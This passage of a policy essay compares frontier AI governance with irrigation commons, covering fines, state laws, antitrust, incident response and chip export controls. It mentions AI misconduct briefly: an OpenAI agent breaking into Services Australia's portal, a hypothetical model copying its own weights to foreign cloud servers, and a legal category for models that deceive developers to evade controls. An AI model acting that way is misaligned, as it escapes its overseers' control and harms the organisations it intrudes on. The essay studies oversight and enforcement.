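Neither company used the exercise to smear the other, and each reported some results that favoured its competitor. But the models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the outcome. Relations were also fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said access for safety testing would continue.

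Two companies that test each other's models can also trade favours. A rotation in which no company tests its own tester would make this harder. For example, OpenAI might test Google's models, Google test Anthropic's, and Anthropic test OpenAI's. All the companies would have to use the same tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that the software around a model can matter as much as the model itself, according to EconoTimes. A tester without that software could easily underestimate what a rival's agent can do.

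Cross-testing would reveal capabilities and some weaknesses in safeguards, but not what agents do inside a company or whether it has done a secret training run, which records of chip use might show. Somebody has to go inside the company to check those. METR tentatively plans to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, and the companies could agree beforehand that each may choose some of the questions METR puts to the others. Their engineers know where they would hide something themselves, and METR could look there without giving them access to a rival company.

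## What penalties and what government backing would an agreement need?

If an inspector found that an AI developer had secretly started a forbidden training run, someone would have to penalize the developer. In Mula, a fine of about a day's wage was usually enough. AI developers have few ways to punish one another, and the fines that governments can impose on them vary enormously. For a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than two minutes' revenue in California and about eleven days' revenue in the European Union.

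### What rivals can do to each other

The mildest penalty is publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to using it when they published unflattering results from testing each other's models, though neither accused the other of breaking an agreement. Publicity can also hurt the accuser, because if the public thinks AI companies are much the same, exposing a careless rival damages trust in all of them. This gives every company a reason to keep quiet.

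An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could expel a member or stop sending it warnings. No expulsion from the Forum is publicly known, and either penalty would harm people who had broken no rule, because a developer that stops hearing about new jailbreaks leaves its users and the public less protected. In an irrigation system, a farmer who loses a turn at the canal bears the loss alone. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in 2025, it kept access open for safety testing.

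A financial penalty would be better aimed. Each developer could leave a deposit with a neutral party and lose it by breaking the agreement. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes bonds of this kind for companies that fail to act when a danger they have described in advance appears. To deter cheating, the deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If breaking a three-month pause would earn a company $500 million, and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit must be more than

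$500 million / 0.5 = $1 billion.

The largest developers could afford such a deposit. It might also avoid the retaliation that disrupted some of the laboratory games with fines, because no rival would decide whom to punish. But American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the loss, and nobody can reliably estimate the loss from a slightly higher chance of catastrophe.

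### What the new laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

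The details for California and New York are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares both with the Illinois law, SB 315. For the European Union, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the fines, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the deadlines in the code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act.

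| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
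| EU, AI Act | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The state laws bring safety frameworks closer to rules in Ostrom's sense, because a state's attorney general can now sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and in California it can change the text if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer about to break a promise may therefore be able to rewrite it first. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less.

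The duty to report is narrow because California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm.

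The OpenAI agent that broke into Services Australia's portal injured nobody, and California's law would probably not have required the company to report a similar break-in. The European code might have covered it, and allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI told the agency 29 days after recording the incident.

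Rivals will learn little from the reports that companies file. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027. New York will do the same from 2028. A developer that promised restraint on condition that its rivals complied could not use these publications to check whether they had.

### How large are the fines?

A fine of $1 million is

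1 million / 500 million = 0.2 per cent

of yearly revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, or about seventeen and a half hours' worth. A day's wage is about 0.3 per cent of a year's, so for the smallest company with the full set of duties, the maximum first fine is close to the average fine in Mula.

Most frontier developers are far larger. A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3 per cent of Alphabet's revenue at more than €9 billion, which implies yearly revenue of over €300 billion. At that rate Alphabet earns the price of a first violation in less than two minutes. (Revenue is not profit, and much of Alphabet's has nothing to do with AI, but the same company pays the fine.)

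The European maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. Mula's bylaws capped fines at about a week's wage, so the European maximum is the only one of the four that remains comparable to Mula's for the largest companies. A fixed fine, like a fixed volume of river water, does not adjust when conditions change. If a developer's revenue doubles in a year, the American fines become half as large relative to that revenue.

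New York originally set its fines ten times higher. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one, until lawmakers amended the act. California's bill also started at $10 million. Even the higher fines would have been less than Alphabet's revenue for one hour.

### Why Mula could manage with small fines

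In Mula, a convicted farmer paid for the stolen water as well as a fine, so the fine alone did not have to cancel out the gain from the theft. The payment for the water averaged 11 pesetas and the fine about 5. None of the three state laws makes a developer hand over what it earned from a violation. Suppose a company skips a promised test, releases its model two weeks early and earns an extra $40 million. Under the state laws it would pay at most $1 million for a first violation and keep the rest, whereas on Mula's principle it would hand over the full $40 million and pay a fine as well.

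Mula's farmers paid roughly four times as much for repeat offences as for first ones. New York and Illinois triple their maximum penalty for repeat violations, while California does not raise its maximum. In the Mula model, much of the deterrent came from the prospect of losing leniency later, but in New York each further violation can cost a convicted developer only $2 million more than the first. The total could grow if a court counted every missing document or every day as a separate violation. New York also sets a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to register with the state.

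The remaining condition was that thieves would probably get caught. California's regulators rely mainly on what companies send them and on employees who speak up. The law protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they go to the attorney general, and large developers must also give them an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. Because these employees see what happens inside, they may be the closest equivalent to the neighbour waiting beside the canal. Unlike the neighbour, though, they don't lose anything when their employer skips a test, and they risk friends and a career by speaking up.

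Illinois goes further by requiring an outside auditor to check every year, from 2028, whether each large developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must have access to everything the audit reasonably requires, and may not have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor, can forbid note-taking, and sends the state a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers have little experience of formal audits.

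New York and Illinois also charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. This resembles the Nepalese forest where every household helped to pay the guards. However, the developers do not supervise the officials they help to pay, and those officials mostly read reports instead of inspecting in person.

The American fines may still work for paperwork. Filing an incident report on time costs a company little, so even a small fine can be enough to make it comply, and a lawsuit by an attorney general would also embarrass it. But delaying a leading model by three months costs far more than $3 million. To enforce a promise to delay, a law would need fines in proportion to revenue, or a power to take back what the company gained by breaking the promise.

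### When an agreement to be careful is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some such agreements, such as price-fixing, without hearing a defence. Felstead warns that a joint pause might fall into that category. Even a court that did hear a defence might refuse to consider safety.

In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from competing for work on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and left Congress to decide whether competition is too dangerous in a particular industry. Developers that paused together because racing was unsafe would be making much the same argument.

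Penalties between rivals also raise an antitrust problem. In 1985, the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member, but it set a stricter standard for cooperatives that control something competitors need. An AI forum that expelled a company and so cut it off from essential safety information could face a claim under that stricter standard.

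The suspicion behind these rules is reasonable, because it can be hard to tell from outside whether companies have agreed to go slowly for the public's sake or their own. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

European law can make an exception for an agreement between competitors if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than it has to, and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop selling the least energy-efficient washing machines. A joint refusal to release models that fail a common safety test would be similar in form, but its benefit would be much harder to measure than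 a washing machine's electricity use.

The EU's 2025 code of practice encourages developers to share testing methods and information about risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds that agreements to share these must comply with EU law, so the code offers no new exemption from it.

Developers could try to use two existing routes in the United States. One is the Defense Production Act, which lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

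The other route is state law. In the 1940s California limited how many raisins its growers could sell, which would have been an illegal cartel if the growers had arranged it alone. The Supreme Court allowed the scheme in 1943 because the state had imposed it. Later decisions require a state to clearly set out its policy of replacing competition and to actively supervise the companies. None of the three state AI laws does this, since each requires every developer to follow its own framework. A future state law could require developers to follow a common limit, but a state official would have to control the limit rather than just receive a copy of it.

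### How much should the state do?

Some proposals leave most regulation to private bodies. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments should set safety targets, license private regulators to meet them, and require each developer to hire one. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. Developers that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would gain protection from some lawsuits, and would lose that protection as a penalty for bad behaviour.

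Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and update their standards faster than a legislature can. But they might also compete for customers by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but only if its own staff knew enough about AI to recognise leniency.

Binding regulation applies even to companies that would never join an agreement. The European Commission can demand documents, then examine a model directly, including its source code, and finally order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. A company that refuses to supply information or give access risks the same fine of up to 3 per cent of its revenue. During the process, a company can offer promises that the Commission then makes legally binding, so developers could use this procedure to make a voluntary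 commitment enforceable.

Christoph doubts that the Commission has enough people to use these powers well, and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. He compares the AI rules with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but did not fine the company until two years after opening the case, in December 2025.

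Under a third arrangement, developers would write their own agreement, and an authority would impose terms only if they failed to agree. This leaves technical choices to the people who understand them and, in theory, gives everyone a reason to settle. The Colorado River negotiations support only part of that theory. The Interior Department could adopt a plan that the Lower Basin states had already agreed on, but the threat of federal action did not bring the Upper and Lower Basins together, because the Upper Basin expected to lose less from a federal plan than from a deal.

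Each party's expectations about what happens if talks fail therefore matter as much as whether a backstop exists. Suppose an agreement would delay each of two developers by three months, and a government would impose a six-month delay on both if they could not agree. Signing would spare each developer three months of delay. But if the government has power over only one of them, the other would be delayed three months if it signed and not at all if it refused, and its refusal would delay its rival by six months.

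The Colorado process would also be too slow for AI. The department signed its plan nine months after the states missed their November 2025 deadline. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine months. A government backing an agreement between developers would have to publish its fallback terms before the talks began, so that they could take effect on the day the talks failed.

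Anthropic has circulated a bill in Congress with a different kind of backstop. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That might stop a disaster, but it would put little pressure on companies to agree beforehand, because failing to agree would have no consequences by itself.

### Who would settle a dispute?

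Developers would also disagree about what an agreement meant. One might count ten small training runs separately while another counted them as a single large one. Developers now have no shared tribunal, and the American state laws send violations to ordinary courts.

Courts are slow compared with AI development. Nevada sued over the Colorado plan on 24 August 2026, and 74 days later the federal government was still asking for more time to respond. If the tasks that AI models can handle double in size every four months, they would grow by about half in 74 days. Valencia's water court, by contrast, cannot postpone a case for more than 21 days.

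A panel for AI could borrow that limit. Engineers and lawyers from outside the accused company would hear the evidence in private and publish a short decision on questions such as whether the ten runs broke the agreement. The company would have to pause the disputed work until the panel decided, and an accuser who acted in bad faith would have to pay for the delay. Lawyers would matter more than they do in Valencia, because the sums are larger and a court might later have to enforce the decision.

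### When an incident spreads beyond one company

Some emergencies would leave no time for even a three-week hearing. Suppose a model copies its weights, the numbers that make it work, to servers it has rented from a cloud company abroad. Its developer might want to watch the copy to find out what it is doing. The cloud company might want to delete everything immediately, which would destroy the evidence. A rival developer whose model has the same flaw might not know that anything had happened.

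Safety frameworks describe how each company will try to prevent a disaster, but rarely how companies, cloud providers and governments will act together if prevention fails. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. Preparing a joint response is a public good, so companies will tend to do too little of it. Uncertainty about how much is needed makes this worse. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, players contributed too little to avert a catastrophe when they did not know how much it would take, even though they understood the stakes.

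Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model escaping without being able to improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. The plan states what would trigger action, what they would do and which resources they have set aside.
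3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and conflicts, and runs exercises.

In the escaped model example, the second step would reveal that one company planned to watch the copy and another to delete it, so the two could resolve the conflict in advance. The authority could restrict who sees the plans. A company that filed good plans might get easier access to public computing or government contracts, and one that ignored its own plan might lose its bond.

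Nobody has tested the registry, and Mengesha lists several ways it could fail. Companies might file impressive plans that they could not carry out, and officials might mistake the filing for preparation. The scenarios might not include the emergency that occurs. Mengesha replies that a partial scheme between willing companies would still reduce uncertainty, and that starting with an imperfect one is better than waiting for a perfect one. The case for starting early is strong because exercises demand less of companies than a pause would and do not require rivals to restrict their products.

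*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly calls for joint incident response, so that a discovery at one company quickly improves safeguards elsewhere. The state laws don't ensure this. They require a developer to report a critical incident to the state and allow officials to share the report with other parts of government, but they don't require either to warn rival developers.

### Could Washington override the states?

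The three state laws matter well beyond those states. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the laws as "essentially a national framework". The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. They may have wanted rules that also bind their rivals, though the bill required little that they were not already doing, apart from the audits.

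Congress could replace all three state laws. California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents in place of their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 he signed an order on frontier AI safety that created a voluntary government review of new models.

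Companies have a fair complaint about conflicting duties, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as part of an "emerging patchwork". A single federal law could raise fines in proportion to revenue, exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and impose terms if developers failed to agree. No state can do all three. But a federal law that only cancelled the state laws would remove the few penalties American developers now face for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company told The Next Web that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

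### Two governments with nobody above them

The US government could not fine DeepSeek for a training run in China, however good its laws were. Any penalty there would have to come from the Chinese government, so an agreement covering developers in both countries would depend on each government punishing its own companies.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with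 AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement issued after the talks.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British AI law. If so, Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

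The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry a warning, as the Danube's alarm system does, but nobody has announced plans to give it any of the four features Tir and Stinnett identify in river treaties: joint monitoring, dispute resolution, enforcement, and a body with some authority of its own. The British proposal comes closer because its independent checks could become joint monitoring, but it does not yet specify who would do the checking or what would happen to a country that failed.

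Governments can also agree to "human control" while meaning different things by it, as they can with "equitable use" in a water treaty. A limit that inspectors could measure would be harder to agree on but easier to enforce. It would also need frequent revision. The United States and Mexico leave such revisions to their standing water commission. An AI treaty would need such a commission even more, because a limit on training written in 2027 could be out of date within a year.

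## Could control over chips work like control over a canal intake?

The US government cannot fine DeepSeek, but it can forbid Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell DeepSeek its best products. Frontier developers depend on chips that pass through a few companies, much as farmers on a canal depend on its intake. Whoever controls the supply could in principle deliver only to developers that keep their safety commitments. It is less clear why a supplier would do this, since refusing a customer means losing a sale. Upstream water users face a similar choice when they leave water for others, and economists have worked out what it takes to persuade them.

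### The price of leaving water in the river

In a simple example, a river has two users, A upstream and B downstream. Ten units of water enter above A and none enter below, so B gets only what A lets pass. A user who takes *x* units gains 10*x* − *x*²/2, measured in money. The first unit is worth 9.5 to either of them, and the tenth only 0.5.

If A ignores B, it takes all ten units and gains 100 − 50 = 50. The table shows what happens as A lets more water pass.

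| Units A lets pass | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total | Least B must pay A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 59 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 25.5 | 71 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 25.5 | 45.5 | 71 | 24.5 |

The total is highest when each takes five. A then gets 12.5 less than if it took everything, so it will agree only if B pays it at least that much. B gains 37.5, so it could easily afford the payment.

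Ambec and Sprumont (2002), in *Sharing a river*, looked for a fair price. They required that no group of users should end up with less than it could achieve with the water it controls, or with more than it could achieve if nobody else were there. van den Brink, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues (2011), in *Independence Axioms for Water Allocation*, restate the rule that follows and extend it to simpler benefit functions, including the one used here. Let *v*ⱼ be the most that the first *j* users, counting from upstream, can gain together from the water that enters along their stretch. User *j* should then receive

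*v*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ₋₁,

which is the value that user adds by joining those above. In the example *v*₁ is 50 and *v*₂ is 75, so A gets 50 and B gets 25. B pays exactly 12.5 and keeps the whole gain from the deal, while A is no better off than if it had never heard of B.

The rule assumes that A owns the water entering on its land. Van den Brink and colleagues contrast this with the principle that a country may use its water only if it does not harm others. In its extreme form, that principle entitles B to all the water flowing from upstream. The water would be divided the same way, but instead of B paying A, A would pay B 12.5 for the right to take five units.

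A deal that leaves A barely willing is also fragile. If a drought cuts the flow to six units, A could gain 42 by taking them all, but only 22 by passing on the promised five and collecting 12.5. The two could still do better by taking three units each, but A would now need 16.5 to agree, so B would be paying more for less water. In *Hot Stuff*, Ambec and Dinar (2010) found that the agreement that survives the most severe droughts gives upstream countries as much as the two fairness limits allow.

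### Paying in labour

Farmers at the bottom of a canal often have little money, but they can offer labour. The best evidence that this matters comes from Nepal. Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* summarises research on 231 irrigation systems there, 183 run by farmers and 48 by a government agency. Of the farmer-run systems, 53 per cent delivered adequate water predictably to the tail end of the canal, compared with 11 per cent of the agency-run systems.

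The agency's systems mostly had better equipment, including steel gates and cement-lined canals. In *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal*, Regmi reviews two other comparisons with similar results. Ostrom and Gardner found that three times as many farmer-run systems had abundant water at the tail end in winter and spring, when rivers run low. Wai Fung Lam's 1998 study found better maintenance and higher yields on farmer-run systems, and nearly twice as much trust among the farmers.

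Ostrom attributes much of the difference to the headworks, the dam and gates that divert water from the river. Many farmers' groups built theirs from mud and wood and often had to repair or rebuild them. The farmers near the intake were too few to do this work alone. The groups decided at annual meetings who would get water and who would supply labour, and the farmers at the far end of the canal could use their labour to bargain for water.

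Permanent headworks saved most of that labour, so farmers near the intake no longer needed their neighbours and could water their own fields thoroughly before letting any water pass. Systems with permanent headworks did worse on average than those without. Canal lining is also modern engineering, but it left upstream farmers still needing their neighbours, and systems with fully lined canals did well because less water seeped away before it reached the tail.

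According to Regmi, the government replaced five farmer-run irrigation systems in the Dang valley with a single system that had permanent headworks and lined canals. It appointed a new committee that included none of the five systems' water managers. All five villages had received adequate water before, but only three received it consistently afterwards.

These comparisons are observational. Farmers' systems that collapsed completely may be missing from the count, and the agency may have built on harder sites, although Ostrom reports that the gap remained after allowing for size and slope. In the Chitwan district, Regmi found that farmers followed the rules more closely on steep, seasonal rivers, where the works needed frequent repair, than on gentle rivers that flowed all year, which fits the labour explanation. But the farmers on the gentle rivers still had better harvests, so the steep-river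 farmers' need for one another did not make up for having less water.

### What players do at the head of the canal

*Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) tested the bargain with villagers in Colombia and Thailand and with students in Bogotá and Bangkok. The participants played in 32 groups of five and could not talk to one another. In each round every player received ten tokens and chose how many to spend on the irrigation works. A group that spent 20 tokens in total produced 20 units of water, while 25 tokens produced 40 units and 41 produced 95. The players then took water in order, from A to E, and each unit was worth the same as a token kept.

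The groups averaged 72 tokens a round in the first ten rounds. They would have earned 50 if every player had been purely selfish and spent nothing, and 104 if they had cooperated perfectly. Player E, at the downstream end, put more into the irrigation works on average than they got back.

Groups punished A for taking a large share of the water by spending less on the works in the next round. They spent an average of 22.55 tokens after A took a fifth or less, and 17.71 after A took half or more. This modest drop in spending would halve the output of the works, from 40 units to 20.

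Even so, one round of retaliation would not persuade a selfish A to share, because half of 20 units is 10, while a fifth of 40 is only 8. The threat is effective if A keeps taking half and spending falls below 16 tokens, because the works then produce at most 5 units and A gets at most 2.5. An upstream user who expects to leave soon, or who thinks the contest will soon be over, has little reason to worry about that later loss.

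Janssen and colleagues call the upstream players "stationary bandits", the economist Mancur Olson's term for rulers who tax people steadily instead of robbing them of everything at once. Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011) compared two studies and found the same pattern. Players at the head of the canal took more than an equal share, but downstream players revolted if those at the head took far too much.

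After ten rounds the groups voted on a new rule, and 22 of the 32 chose to rotate who went first. The rotation backfired. Players spent more on the works when they were about to go first, took most of the water when they did, and spent less when they were further down. Valencia's farmers also take turns, but they can see one another and employ guards, whereas these players saw only totals. Seven groups chose an equal quota with occasional inspections. In those groups A seldom took half the water, and when A did, spending in the next round averaged 14.8 tokens, compared with 26.9 after A had taken a fifth or less.

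Upstream players behave better when people can talk. In the laboratory game in *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas* (Janssen, Anderies and Joshi, 2011), players could exchange messages. Those at the head of the canal tended to limit how much water they took, and those at the tail responded by investing. A preregistered replication under the same title (Jarke-Neuert, 2023), run in a different laboratory with greater statistical power, found the same results more strongly.

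However, sudden change weakened cooperation. After round ten, Anderies and colleagues exposed some of their student groups to unpredictable and sometimes severe damage to the irrigation works. Those groups had been achieving about half of the possible gain over selfish play, and this fell to about a sixth. AI developers have to cooperate in conditions that change at least as abruptly.

### From lithography machines to AI models

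The developers' supply chain has the fewest companies at its start. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses them to make processors that Nvidia, Google and others design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory these processors need. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres and rent them to developers, some of which also own data centres.

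Developers compete for chips as farmers compete for water, but a chip seller can easily refuse a customer. Compute is therefore a private good, not a common-pool resource.

The chip market resembles Mula's water auction more than Valencia's system of taking turns. Mula's water owners sold to whoever paid, regardless of how the buyer treated other farmers. Ostrom's design principles were meant for people who struggle to exclude one another, so they offer little guidance to a seller who can refuse a customer.

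Restraint upstream also has the opposite effect on those downstream. An upstream farmer who takes less water leaves more for the farms below, so those farmers have a reason to pay for it. If a chip supplier holds back for the sake of safety, developers get fewer chips, and no developer will pay for that, except perhaps to have its rivals receive fewer. The general public would benefit, but they are not customers of ASML or TSMC.

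| Stage | Leading companies | What it needs from those below | Would it gain if developers slowed down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Orders, and sometimes money for research | It would sell fewer machines |
| Chip and memory making | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Enough demand to justify factories that take years to build | It would risk idle factories |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Sales, and software written for its chips | It would sell less, though Google might gain if only its rivals slowed |
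| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Long rental contracts, and customers that do not endanger its network | It would lose rent but face fewer security incidents |

The last column is an inference from how each company earns its money. All of them would also suffer in a catastrophe, or in a public backlash severe enough to stop data centre construction. But each can leave prevention to the others, which is the usual difficulty with a public good.

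Suppliers sometimes need their customers' help as well as their money. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy a combined 23 per cent of ASML and contribute €1.38 billion to its research, largely to speed up the next generation of lithography. This was close to the Nepalese bargain, since the chip makers were helping to develop machines they would depend on. They used their influence to get better machines sooner and had no reason to want slower progress.

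A supplier's dependence on particular buyers also varies with the market. When demand exceeds supply, a cloud company can replace a departing developer within days, so no single customer has much bargaining power. When a few customers place most of the orders, losing one can cut a supplier's revenue sharply. In one quarter of 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Size is a poor guide to bargaining power because position in the supply chain also matters. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) warns that studies of inequality among irrigators can miss the effects of location if they look only at wealth. Similarly, Microsoft is very rich but is still downstream of TSMC in the chip supply chain.

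### Renting from a rival

Google fits the two-user river best, because it can train its own models on its chips or let others use them. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would get access to up to one million of Google's chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google gave up capacity it could have used to compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic paid for it, as B paid A. Google also owns part of Anthropic.

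Other developers have similar ties. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, but in November 2025 it also signed a $38 billion contract to provide computing to OpenAI. Later that month Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI relies heavily on Microsoft and has also rented computing from Google. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models.

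These arrangements give rivals a stake in one another's survival, like that of farmers at the top and bottom of a Nepalese canal. They are also open to abuse, since Google could cut off Anthropic during a close race and cite safety, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether that was the real reason. An independent evaluator, not the supplier, would have to decide whether the customer had broken its commitments.

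So far the payments have been for chips rather than restraint. The two-user river example explains why Google would supply a competitor, but not why it would attach safety conditions that might drive the competitor to Microsoft. To prevent that, all the large suppliers would have to impose similar terms, but if they agreed to do so, an American court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. A single supplier has more freedom, because the Supreme Court held in 1919 that a company may generally choose its customers if it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The monopoly exception could matter for a company as dominant as Nvidia.

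### Making supply depend on safety

Chips might serve as a similar control point because they are much easier to control than ideas. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators can detect, count and withhold large amounts of compute, and that very few companies make the chips. The location of a chip can also be easier to establish than the meaning of a safety test result.

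A rough calculation shows the scale involved. The threshold in the three American state laws is 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

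Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be enough. But a registry could still ignore universities and small companies and record only large batches. Each seller would report the serial numbers and the buyer, and each buyer would report where the chips were and whether it had resold them. Inspectors would not have to count everything. If a tenth of a company's declared chips had disappeared, a random check of 30 would find at least one missing with a probability of

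1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 per cent.

Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that uses this kind of delay. The method does not show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would still have to check whether a developer had started a forbidden training run.

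Suppliers could then match the penalty to the offence. A developer that filed a safety report late might wait an extra month for a small part of its next delivery, while one that hid a large training run might get no new chips until an evaluator had examined it. Delaying new chips would hurt a developer's users less than switching off its servers.

Suspending chip deliveries would also take effect slowly. A developer that has a million chips and normally receives another 100,000 a month would have 1 million instead of 1.3 million after a three-month suspension, or 23 per cent fewer. That is a serious loss in a race, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Only the data centre's operator could do that, and if the developer owns the data centre, the operator is the developer itself.

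### What the law already controls

Governments have made chip supply conditional for years, though for national security reasons. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there.

The closest precedent for a safety condition is a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have limited chip exports to most of the world but let approved data centre operators buy more if they met security standards. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to start complying.

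In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. It capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers, required independent testing of the chips in the United States, and expected buyers to show adequate security. So a government can attach detailed terms to chip sales, though none of these terms concerned whether the buyer tested its models for catastrophic risks.

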